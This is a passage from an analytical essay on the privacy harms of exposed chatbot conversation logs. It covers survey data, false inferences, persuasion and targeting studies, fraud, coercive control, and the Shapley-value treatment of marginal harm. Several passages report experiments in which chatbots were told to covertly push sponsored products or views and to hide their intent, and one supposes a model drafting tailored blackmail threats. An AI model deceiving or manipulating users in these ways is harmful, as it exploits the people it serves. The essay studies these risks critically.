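Exposure of chats is worse than exposure of therapy notes in other ways. Therapists summarise and leave things out, while a conversation log preserves the user's own words with the time of each message, which may be more humiliating to see in public. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tell both therapists and chatbots even their dangerous thoughts, but no professional with a duty of confidentiality receives the chats, and automated systems usually screen them first.

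Chatbot conversations are also easier for other people at home to read than a therapist's notes. Nissenbaum quotes an American rule under which a clinic may show patients their own psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's approval. Chatbot users can reread their conversations whenever they like, and so can anyone who picks up their phone. Carla's husband would have to break into a clinic's systems to read a therapist's notes about her.

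The Vastaamo thief also sent everybody much the same threat. A thief with a chatbot company's database could have a language model search it for the few per cent of users with the most to lose and write each of them a threat that mentioned their secret. Most users would then be safer than Vastaamo's patients were, but those few could be in more danger.

### What 300 users thought

Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate 14 kinds of personal information. Eighty-two per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The table shows some of the other ratings.

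| Information | Highly sensitive | Sensitive | Not sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of health | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Location over time | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| Content of phone conversations | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Websites visited | 22% | 62% | 16% |
| Chatbot conversations | 22% | 60% | 18% |
| Purchasing habits | 18% | 49% | 33% |
| Content of emails | 7% | 34% | 59% |

The ratings for chats and browsing history were too close to tell apart statistically, while location over time was rated clearly higher than both. At first sight, this is evidence against treating chats as the most harmful record.

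The result for emails is hard to believe. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans a similar question in 2014, about half called the content of their emails very sensitive. Surprisingly, 57% of Tran and colleagues' respondents called information about who their friends are highly sensitive. Perhaps the labels for emails and friends got swapped. Until someone repeats the survey, we shouldn't rely much on the finding that people consider chats more sensitive than emails.

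Ratings like these are most useful for judging subjective harm. Calo suggests estimating it by multiplying how much people dislike being watched by how extensive the watching is, and a sensitivity rating is a rough measure of the dislike. Ratings are a much weaker guide to objective harm, because people may not know what others can infer from a record or do with it.

The ratings also don't measure how much a record reveals about someone's mind. Social Security numbers scored highest, with 98% of respondents calling them highly sensitive. They reveal no thoughts or feelings, but criminals can use them to open accounts in other people's names. People may have rated location highly for a similar reason, since they can easily imagine a stalker using it.

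The average is a particularly poor guide here because each person gave one rating to all chats, from recipes to suicidal thoughts. Nearly all respondents (96%) used ChatGPT to look for information, and Tran and colleagues suggest this may be why respondents rated chats and browsing history similarly. Only 27% had used it for mental health support, and 21% had discussed personal relationships. Someone in Carla's position might well call her chats the most sensitive thing she owns, but her rating would barely change the average. The respondents were also younger and better educated than Americans in general.

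In the survey's other experiment, each respondent judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. Asking for consent, anonymizing the chats and removing personal details all made the sharing more acceptable or less worrying, but only by a few points on a 100-point scale. Whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurer, a technology company or a charity made no detectable difference. This seems to challenge Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which predicts that recipients matter. But all the recipients were institutions, and respondents disliked the sharing in general, rating its appropriateness 38 out of 100 on average. The recipient would probably have mattered more if the choices had included a husband or a boss.

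### When the conclusion is wrong

In the examples so far, observers have mostly learned something true. A false conclusion about someone can also harm them, even if they did nothing to invite it.

Thelma Arnold's searches included "hand tremors", "bipolar" and "nicotine effects on the body". An insurer might have taken her for a smoker with a psychiatric illness. She told the *New York Times* that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, one of whom was trying to quit smoking. Another AOL user had searched for "how to kill your wife", and bloggers speculated about him for weeks. They couldn't tell from the file whether he was planning a murder or writing a thriller.

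Even a true report can lead readers to a false conclusion. The Pillar acknowledged that it had no evidence of Burrill contacting minors, but it discussed his use of Grindr alongside the church's record on child abuse, and some readers probably connected the two.

American courts have been reluctant to call a false record harmful until someone acts on it. The credit agency TransUnion wrongly marked thousands of people as potential terrorists. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that most of the 8,185 people in the lawsuit had suffered no concrete injury, because TransUnion hadn't sent their reports to any business. Citron and Solove object that the error was already a harm. They compare it to a visitor throwing all your clothes and books on the floor, which doesn't lower the value of your house but leaves you to clean up. A false note in a chatbot's memory, such as one that turns a few bad nights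 into insomnia, does a smaller harm of the same kind, which becomes more serious if the note reaches an insurer.

Chats can cause more or fewer of these mistakes than other records, depending on how readily observers act. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 married people, 120 visited an address with a law firm, and 100 of them had no plan to leave their spouse. Thirty people told a chatbot that they were planning to leave, and five of them had no such plan. If spouses confronted everybody in both groups, the visits would lead to 100 false accusations and the chats to five. But a cautious spouse, who acted only when a plan was more likely than not, would ignore the visit and believe the message, so the only false accusations would be the five from chats. Models also misjudge some groups far more often than others.

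The consequences are most serious when the police are involved. Cheon and colleagues describe a Florida woman who told Claude she was going to carry out an armed attack on a sheriff's office. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her in September 2026. Cheon and colleagues warn that reports like this can expose people to investigation when they have written threatening words but prepared nothing. A company can also make the mistake of not reporting a user. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence and didn't tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February.

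Correcting a false conclusion drawn from a chat can also require revealing an unusual amount of private information. If Carla's husband misreads her purchase of a lockable box, she can show him the tax papers inside. But if he finds a message about leaving him that was part of a short story, her best proof would be the rest of the log, so she would have to show him everything else she has told the chatbot.

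## Does knowing a person's state of mind make them easier to exploit?

Suppose a loan company learned from Carla's chats that she is frightened at night, has saved £3,000 and needs a deposit for a flat by June. It could advertise an expensive loan to her at one in the morning, in words that suggest waiting is dangerous. This would harm her only if the chats revealed a weakness, the company fitted a message or a price to it, and Carla then acted against her own interests in a way that an ordinary advert wouldn't have caused.

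The first step is fairly secure for anything people state outright. It is less secure for personality. Cögendez and colleagues did better than chance only in some cases when they inferred it from real ChatGPT histories. Most of the disagreement is about the other two steps.

### From $9.99 to one person's weak moment

In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar described how companies profit from mental habits that most shoppers share, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. Calo argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that digital records also let companies find, or even trigger, one person's weaknesses. He cited a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products at such "prime vulnerability moments". With enough data, a doughnut shop could work out when a man who is trying not to snack is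 least able to resist, and text him then.

Ordinary targeted advertising matches people with products they are likely to want. Calo was more worried about "persuasion profiling", in which advertisers tailor the pitch for the same product to each person. For example, they might describe a toothpaste as "best selling" to someone who tends to follow the crowd, but use "while supplies last" for someone who hates to miss out.

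He also predicted that companies would use what they knew about people to get them to reveal more, a practice he called "disclosure ratcheting". In his example, a computer remarks that it tends to be optimistic about life and asks whether the user is too. This question would have seemed odd on a shopping website in 2014, but a chatbot could ask it in almost any conversation.

Calo conceded that he was partly speculating. The early signs he cited included a patent application and researchers who had gone to work for advertising companies. Sceptics reply that advertisers have always looked for weaknesses and that people have overestimated new methods before. Calo himself mentions the subliminal advertising experiments of the 1950s, which caused a panic before later writers debunked them.

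### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum distinguish three kinds of influence. Persuasion openly gives a person reasons and leaves the choice to them. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, as a gunman does. Manipulation interferes with a person's decision-making in ways they don't notice or understand.

In their example, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. If friends parade martinis in front of you, they tempt you but don't manipulate you, because you can see what they are doing. If other friends secretly agree to fill your social media with articles about alcohol and weight gain, they manipulate you, even though they steer you towards a decision you would approve of.

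Other philosophers think manipulation can happen in the open. Anne Barnhill gives the example of a blatant guilt trip, and Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that the colleague will miss a promotion. Susser and colleagues answer that the colleague either couldn't resist, and so was coerced, or could have resisted and acted on bad reasons. They may be right about what "manipulation" means, but either way the employee exploited his colleague's weakness. Exploitation is therefore a broader concern than manipulation, and it doesn't depend on secrecy.

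### Adverts for introverts

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known field evidence on messages tailored to their recipients. The researchers ran three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by a single Like associated with a trait. For example, they counted people who liked the science fiction series *Stargate* as introverts. In the first two campaigns, each group saw some adverts that matched its personality and some written for the opposite type. The third campaign promoted a game whose likely players were mostly introverted, so it compared the company's usual advert with one written for introverts.

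The last two columns below show purchases or app installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

| Product | Trait | People reached | Matching advert | Other advert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty products | Extraversion | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | Openness | 84,176 | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,250 | 374 | 324 |

A matching advert raised beauty sales by about half, but the company had to show it to 20,000 people to gain one extra sale. Matching did not change how many people clicked on the beauty adverts, and in the crossword campaign it had a clear effect only on people low in openness.

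Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected to the design in a 2018 letter to the journal, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Eckles accepted the general idea and had done some of the research on persuasion profiling that Calo cites. The letter's objection was that the researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software determined which members of each audience saw which advert, and it showed adverts more often to people it predicted would respond. The introverts who saw the quiet beauty advert might therefore have differed from those who saw the lively one, perhaps by being keener on make-up. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain why each group preferred the adverts designed for it.

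Their reply is partly convincing, because Facebook's choices would have had to favour the matching advert in both groups to explain the results. But nobody outside Facebook could check whether they did. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) warns that advertising platforms' own testing tools still mix up the effect of an advert with the effect of who sees it. The results make it plausible that matching works, but the effect sizes in the table are unreliable.

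### What did GPT-4 gain from personal details?

Experiments with chatbots avoid this problem, because researchers can randomly choose what the chatbot knows. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short debates with another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents received facts about them such as age, education and politics. People had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view when they debated GPT-4 and it had these facts than when they debated a human who didn't.

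That comparison changes both the opponent and the personal details available to it. To learn what the details added, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The estimate is still large, at 49% higher odds with the details, but the true figure could be anywhere from 3% lower to 128% higher. So the experiment doesn't show whether personal details helped.

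*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of the field, went further than the data allowed in suggesting that personalisation was "crucial". It based this on an earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which found that GPT-4 without personal facts did not clearly beat humans. That finding doesn't show that personal facts made a large difference, because a clear effect and an unclear one may be about the same size.

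In a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included nine facts such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive, added 2.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

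This is good evidence that demographic facts add little to political arguments, but it is much weaker evidence about cases like Carla's. Knowing that she fears her husband wouldn't help someone argue with her about farm subsidies, but it could help a great deal in selling her a loan or a security camera. None of the models in these experiments had comparable information about the people they were talking to.

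The results also suggest that private information may often be unnecessary for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive. A company with such a model may gain more from the model than from anything it could learn about the listener.

### A shop assistant that chats

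*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some readers used a search page that put sponsored books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models of the time.

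| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
| --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference to how many people chose a sponsored book until the researchers told the chatbot to sell. Then the share nearly tripled, and only 22% of the people it persuaded noticed any bias. That fell to 15% when the chatbot also tried to hide its intentions.

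It is less clear that anyone acted against their own interests. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. But over 60% of participants took the dollar, so few can have cared much about the book. People might resist persuasion more, or regret their choice more, if the chatbot were selling something with higher stakes, such as a loan.

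The experiment also didn't vary how much the chatbot knew about each shopper. A chatbot described in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* came closer to Calo's ratchet, since it drew personal information out of people and then put sponsored content into its messages. Thirteen per cent more people said it had influenced them than in a version without adverts. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the information and how much from the adverts. In 2024 Microsoft was planning an advertising format for its Copilot chatbot that drew on the whole session rather than just the latest question, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024).

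Secrecy can't fully explain why hidden influence works, because much of the influence survives when people know about it. The "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference to which books people chose. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that a pop-up warning also failed to remove the advantage of political adverts matched to people's openness. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were harder to persuade when they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Perhaps a label on a product shows who paid but not that the friendly assistant is on the seller's side.

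### Do chatbots with memories have more influence?

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to ordinary chatbot use. In one, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot every day for five days. One version had a memory of the earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and the third had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The personalised versions did change how people sought advice and shared information, so memory may matter more for what people reveal than for how much they like the chatbot. The researchers weren't trying to sell anything or push people towards a bad decision.

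*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an attempt to influence people secretly. The researchers built a chatbot and asked participants who already used another chatbot to bring that chatbot's summary of them. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

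The secret version failed mainly because it rarely raised the subject, and when it did, it made only a passing mention, which is weaker than a sustained argument. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so. People also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would cost a real company money.

A lender would have more opportunities with Carla, because she brings up money and moving out herself. Having more opportunities might not help the lender, since the participants who gave the chatbot the most openings were no more persuaded than the rest. But a loan application takes ten minutes, so a lender could benefit from an effect too brief to show up in a later opinion survey. The effect was about three times as large as average among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the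 final survey. Velez and colleagues looked for this pattern only afterwards and warn against reading it as cause and effect, but it is what we would expect if the timing of a message matters.

### Bad nights

Most experiments on messages tailored to the recipient have used lasting traits such as personality, age and politics. The worry about chats is that a company could detect a passing state, such as when someone is too frightened to think clearly, and exploit it.

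Some evidence suggests that moods change financial decisions. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013), Jennifer Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber put some people into a sad mood and offered them a choice between money now and more money later. To avoid waiting three months, the typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less than the typical participant in a neutral mood. People who take out an expensive loan make a similar trade, getting money now but giving up more later. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2018) tried to make people excited or angry, then showed them misleading adverts. Those who became excited or angry were more willing to buy the products than those who stayed calm.

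In both studies the researchers created the mood, so they knew who was in it. A company would have to detect the mood, which would also have to last until the advert arrived. To test all these steps together, researchers would need to find people in real distress, send some of them an offer tailored to that distress at their worst moment, send others the same offer at a random time, and compare how many bad decisions each group made. Ethics committees would probably not approve such a study if the offers could do real damage.

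The best-known case of a company considering something similar came to light in 2017, when *The Australian* newspaper obtained an internal Facebook document about teenagers as young as 14. According to the newspaper, Facebook could work out from their posts, pictures and activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading. It said it had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and had never used it to target adverts. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate hearing that the company had passed such information to advertisers. Meta, which owns Facebook, called her testimony false.

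Susser and colleagues write in their introduction that Facebook "allows advertisers to target vulnerable teenagers" at such moments. This claim is stronger than the leaked document supports, and they report Facebook's denial later in the article. Their observation that Facebook didn't deny its insights could be used this way is better supported. The case is evidence that a company thought it could detect distress and that advertisers might be interested, but not that adverts sold more to unhappy teenagers than to happy ones.

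In the 2017 personality experiments, Matz and her colleagues wrote a puzzle game advert for introverts that began "Phew! Hard day?" The question was about a state of mind, but they sent the advert to a group who were introverted on average, whatever sort of day each person had had. A chatbot company would often know who had had a hard day, because the person would have said so. It is not known whether targeting those people would improve on the modest gain in the table.

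### Can a fair choice still leave someone worse off?

A company can also profit from someone's situation without changing their mind. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalized prices with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website whose customers are businesses. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), they estimated that prices based on what each business had said about itself would earn 19% more profit than the best single price. Customers as a whole lost money, although more than 60% of them paid less than before.

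Those customers weren't in distress, but urgency works the same way. If a letting agent knew that Carla had to move by June and had found nowhere else, he could refuse to lower the rent. Paying it might be her best option, but he would still have used her situation against her. The three-step chain leaves out cases like this because it requires her to act against her interests.

### When one true fact is enough

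Fraud depends much less on psychology than these experiments might suggest. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Tom Jagatic and three colleagues at Indiana University sent students an email linking to a page that asked for their university password. When the email seemed to come from a stranger at the university, 16% entered a valid password, compared with 72% when it seemed to come from a friend. The researchers had taken the friends' names from public web pages. Knowing a friend's name more than quadrupled the success rate, though it had nothing to do with anybody's state of mind.

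Calo noted in 2014 that fraudsters could already buy "sucker lists" of people whom analysts had classed as vulnerable. In January 2021 the marketing data company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle a US criminal case. Its employees had sold lists covering more than 30 million people to clients who sent out fraudulent prize and astrology letters, and many of the victims were elderly. Epsilon had used past transactions to predict who would respond, so its clients could find and defraud vulnerable people without any record of their conversations.

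Chats would still be useful to a fraudster who chose his victims one at a time. He could write to Carla posing as the law firm she had consulted, mention her son's exams and ask for £500 to keep her June date. The true details would make the false request easier to believe, and he wouldn't need to know whether she was an extravert.

Blackmail is coercion in Susser and colleagues' sense, because the victim understands what is happening and sees no acceptable alternative. The threat works only if the secret is either true or believable to others, and its exposure would hurt. Even then it often fails, as it apparently did with nearly all of Vastaamo's patients. But a blackmailer who knew that Carla had £3,000, and whom she was hiding it from, would know how much to demand and whom to threaten to tell.

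Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour by which one partner dominates another, for example by watching her, isolating her and controlling her money. The sociologist Evan Stark made the term widely known in a 2007 book, and coercive control has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. If Carla's husband reads that she will leave in June, he can make it harder for her to leave without changing her mind, for example by emptying the account, turning her sister against her or cancelling the lease on the car.

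However, her state of mind matters more to her husband than to the fraudster. He can read in her messages that she is afraid of how he will react, so he knows a threat would probably work. An advertiser who learned the same thing would have to guess how to use it and might get one chance. Her husband lives with her, so he can try one threat after another and see which makes her stay.

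## How much harm does one more record add?

Suppose Carla's husband has already worked out from her searches, bank statements and movements that she is leaving. Reading her chats might then hardly change what he does to her. The marginal harm argument extends this reasoning to everyone whom companies already track:

1. Companies already hold detailed records of most people.
2. Anyone with those records can already use them in most of the harmful ways that people worry about.
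3. So a conversation log adds little harm.

The log's marginal harm is the extra harm it causes when the other records stay the same. If Carla's husband would take her £3,000 with or without the log, its marginal harm is zero, even if he read it first.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims. Step 1 is largely true of locations and browsing, at least in the United States. Whether step 2 is true depends on what the information is used for. A stalker may need little more than an address, but someone who wants to exploit a woman's fears would learn little about those fears from her movements.

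The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that people seldom state. One is that the harm levels off as records accumulate, so that the fourth record adds less than the first. The other is that the person who would do the harm already has the older records. A data broker's file on Carla, for example, doesn't make her chats any less useful to a colleague who has never seen it.

### A hidden illness and three observers

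In an example with invented figures, 200,000 airline pilots have to report depression and may lose their licences if they do. Five per cent, or 10,000, are depressed and have told nobody at work. A certain pattern of late-night searches is four times as common among depressed pilots (40%) as among the others (10%). Telling a chatbot "I think I'm depressed" is much rarer than the search pattern in both groups, but it is fifty times as common among depressed pilots (5%) as among the others (0.1%). Within each group, pilots who search this way are no more likely than the rest to write the message.

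Three observers want to know whether these pilots are depressed. An online therapy company makes money from showing a pilot an advert if the chance of depression is at least 15%. A blackmailer wants the chance to be at least 50%, because a pilot with nothing to hide might go to the police. A prosecutor who wants to charge a pilot with lying on a medical form needs 90%.

| Evidence about a pilot | Depressed, out of 10,000 | Not depressed, out of 190,000 | Chance of depression | Who would act |
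| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 190,000 | 5% | Nobody |
| Search pattern | 4,000 | 19,000 | 17% | Advertiser |
| Message to a chatbot | 500 | 190 | 72% | Advertiser, blackmailer |
| Both | 200 | 19 | 91% | All three |

We can get the same percentages from odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The search pattern multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 19, or 17%. The message then multiplies them by fifty, giving 200 to 19, or 91%. Without the searches, the message raises the original odds to 50 to 19, or 72%.

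If a pilot has the search pattern, the advertiser gains nothing from the pilot's chats, because it would show the advert whether the chance was 17% or 91%. If the chats didn't contain the message, the chance would fall only slightly and remain above 15%. The chats would help the advertiser find 471 pilots who wrote the message without having the search pattern, but it was already advertising to 23,000.

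The blackmailer gains far more, going from no pilots worth threatening with only the searches to 690 with the chats. The prosecutor can charge 219 pilots using both records, but none using either record alone.

Step 2 of the argument therefore holds for the advertiser but not for the blackmailer. We might miss this difference if we averaged over every use of personal data, because adverts are far more common than blackmail.

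### When the log repeats the searches

The prosecutor's result depends heavily on assuming that the two clues are independent. Suppose instead that every pilot who wrote the message also had the search pattern. Then 500 depressed pilots and 190 others have both, and a pilot with both has a 72% chance of depression, down from 91%. The searches add nothing to what the message already reveals, so the prosecutor's argument fails. Adding the message to the searches still raises the odds of depression a lot, but by a factor of 12.5 instead of 50.

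If someone pasted the same question into a search engine and a chatbot, the second copy would add nothing. Real search and chatbot records probably overlap only partly. Zaman and Garimella call ChatGPT histories "comparable" to search histories and "not redundant", but they never gave a model both together.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) gives the best theoretical support for the idea that each extra piece of data matters less, though it models data from different people rather than different records about one person. In the model, a platform wants to estimate something about each user, such as her tastes, and learns about her partly from the data of people like her. In a simple case, a user's own data halves the platform's uncertainty about her, measured by the average squared error of its estimate. If someone exactly like her has already shared data, that data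 has already halved the uncertainty, and hers removes only another sixth of the original amount.

The same arithmetic works for one person's records if each is an equally noisy measurement of the same trait. The first record removes half of the original uncertainty, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and the fourth a twentieth. A conversation log added after searches, purchases and locations would then reveal very little more. This may be roughly right for age or income, but it is wrong for a plan that left no trace in the other three records.

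Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the extra data can still be harmful. Suppose two women are almost identical, and each would pay £200 to stop a platform from knowing everything about her. That knowledge is worth only £100 to the platform, so the women lose more from sharing than the platform gains. But once either woman has shared, the other has already lost £100 worth of privacy, and she loses only another £33 worth by sharing her own data. In the model, the platform buys both women's data for about £33 each, and each loses £133 worth of privacy. Each woman ends up £100 worse off, even though she is right that her own decision adds little harm.

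### When older records make the log more dangerous

Sometimes a second record is more useful to an observer who already has the first. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and the look of the clouds are substitutes, because each is probably less useful once she has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither alone predicts rain very well, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

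*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes the extremes of how much a second expert can add. If two experts have seen the same coin, the second adds nothing. If each has seen a different coin and the question is whether the coins match, neither expert can help alone, but together they can answer with certainty.

Carla's records could be complements too. Suppose she tells the chatbot that she has put down a deposit on "the flat I saw on Thursday". Her husband can't find the flat from that message alone, and he can't tell which of the forty addresses in her location record for this month matters. With both records, he can identify the flat and be waiting outside when she moves in. The chat log is therefore more dangerous to Carla if somebody has already tracked her, which is the opposite of what the marginal harm argument implies.

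Whether one record makes another redundant depends on the decision being made as well as on the records. Chen and Waggoner asked whether any pieces of information are substitutes for every decision, apart from trivial cases, and their answer was broadly no. It would probably be hard to show, then, that chats and older records are substitutes for every purpose.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *All Substitution Is Local* that one source of information can reduce the value of another only if the first alone might change the observer's decision. The searches alone can lead the therapy company to advertise to a pilot, so they can make the chats less valuable to the company. They can't reduce the value of the chats to the prosecutor, because the searches alone can never lead the prosecutor to charge anyone.

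But two sources can each change a decision without being substitutes. In one such example from Shah and colleagues, having the first source more than doubled the value of the second, because they helped to settle different questions. Similarly, Carla's searches might lead her husband to confront her, but he could still need the log to learn the date.

These results concern how useful information is to the observer, not how much it harms the person it describes. A depressed pilot might be glad of the advert, for example, and a log that changes nobody's decision could still humiliate the person who wrote it.

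### Why the last record looks harmless

Suppose Carla's husband will empty her hidden account as soon as he is sure she is leaving. Her conversation log alone would convince him. Her searches and purchases together would also convince him, but neither would alone. He could read the three records in six different orders.

| Order of reading | Record that convinces him |
| --- | --- |
| Searches, purchases, log | Purchases |
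| Purchases, searches, log | Searches |
| Searches, log, purchases | Log |
| Purchases, log, searches | Log |
| Log, searches, purchases | Log |
| Log, purchases, searches | Log |

The chatbot log adds the whole £3,000 loss if it is counted first and nothing if it is counted last. People who make the marginal harm argument count it last because chatbots are newer than search engines and bank cards. But by the same reasoning, someone who had used a chatbot for years before using a search engine could claim that the searches add no harm.

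All the records can have zero marginal harm at once. If Carla's husband has all three, he could lose any one of them and still be sure from the other two. The three marginal harms then add up to zero, although Carla has lost £3,000.

Lawyers have long known about this problem. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss two campers who carelessly let their fires escape. The fires merge and destroy a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. By that test, neither camper caused the loss, which is absurd. Ferey and Dehez point out that an act can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it.

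The Shapley value measures each cause's contribution as the average amount it adds across every order in which the causes could arrive. In Carla's case, the log is decisive in four of the six orders, so its share is four sixths of £3,000, or £2,000. The searches and the purchases are each decisive in one order, so their shares are £500 each. The shares add up to the actual loss, and none depends on which record came last.

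We could divide the loss in other ways, such as assigning a third to each record. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023), a paper on companies that illegally fixed prices together, argues for the Shapley value by listing conditions that a fair division should meet. One condition is that the shares shouldn't depend on whether we count in tons or kilograms. Classical theorems show that only the Shapley value meets all the conditions.

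When causes follow one another, as data leaks usually do, a court may also want to consider how badly each party behaved. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez show that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches a recommendation that American courts divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility. A chatbot company that left its database open might then owe more than one that protected its data well.

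In 2015, an American appeals court rejected a version of the marginal harm argument. Customers had sued the retailer Neiman Marcus over a data breach, and the company argued that their losses might have come from other large breaches at about the same time, including one at Target. According to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Resurrects Data Breach Class Action and Stymies Standing Challenge*, the court said that a company in this position has to prove that its own breach wasn't the cause. The ruling only let the customers bring their case. Neiman Marcus could still raise the other breaches as a defence later, according to the law firm Hunton.

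### Two murderers and a water cart

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people often make mistakes about harms with many causes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm somebody, even if it does no harm by itself. He imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes any difference, given what the other does, so if we looked only at the effects of each act, we would have to conclude that neither acted wrongly.

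Suppose two companies each leak a record that is enough on its own to ruin Carla's plan. Each could say that the other's leak would have ruined it anyway. If we accept this excuse from one company, we have to accept it from the other, and then nobody is responsible for the loss. The same problem arises if four companies each leak such a record.

Parfit also warns against ignoring very small effects on very many people. In his example, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water they could pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint adds only a thousandth of a pint to each man's share, perhaps too little to notice. But if everyone kept their pint for that reason, the men would get nothing.

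Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts that we shouldn't ignore such small effects but finds Parfit's main arguments for this highly questionable, including his claim that pain can ease slightly without the sufferer noticing. That dispute matters less for data, where the small effect is often a small chance of a large and obvious harm. Suppose stored chats gave each of a billion users an extra one-in-10,000 chance of losing money to fraud. That would add 100,000 victims, even though hardly any user would have reason to worry.

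A simpler objection is that existing wrongs don't justify new ones. A burglar can't defend himself by pointing out that the house had already been burgled. If data brokers had no right to track Carla, it seems perverse for their tracking to make it more acceptable for someone else to expose her chats.

How much a chatbot record adds to the older records also changes as those records change. Suppose a chatbot company keeps Carla's messages for five years because brokers already know so much about her. That reason holds only while others keep tracking her. If a new law makes the brokers delete their files after two years, the same messages become much more revealing by comparison.

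### What a defender can reply

Before discussing the two murderers, Parfit himself gives an example that strongly supports the marginal harm argument. A hundred miners are trapped, and any four people can save them by standing on a platform. Four are already on their way. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins them, those ten people die needlessly, because the four would have saved the miners anyway. Yet dividing credit for the hundred lives equally among five rescuers would make joining seem better, since each rescuer would be credited with saving twenty people.

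The Shapley value would also credit each of the five rescuers with twenty lives, so it is a poor guide to what anyone should do next, though it may help a court decide who should pay after a harm. If Carla has one free hour and her husband already has her searches and purchases, she would do better to spend it moving her £3,000 than deleting the log. Deleting the log wouldn't protect the money, even though the log's Shapley share is £2,000.

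A defender can also use another of Parfit's cases. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit argues that Y should save the other person, because Y's act isn't worse for the dying man, and that X is the real murderer. Similarly, if a newspaper has already published a man's secret, a company that shows his chats to a doctor to save another patient may do him no further harm.

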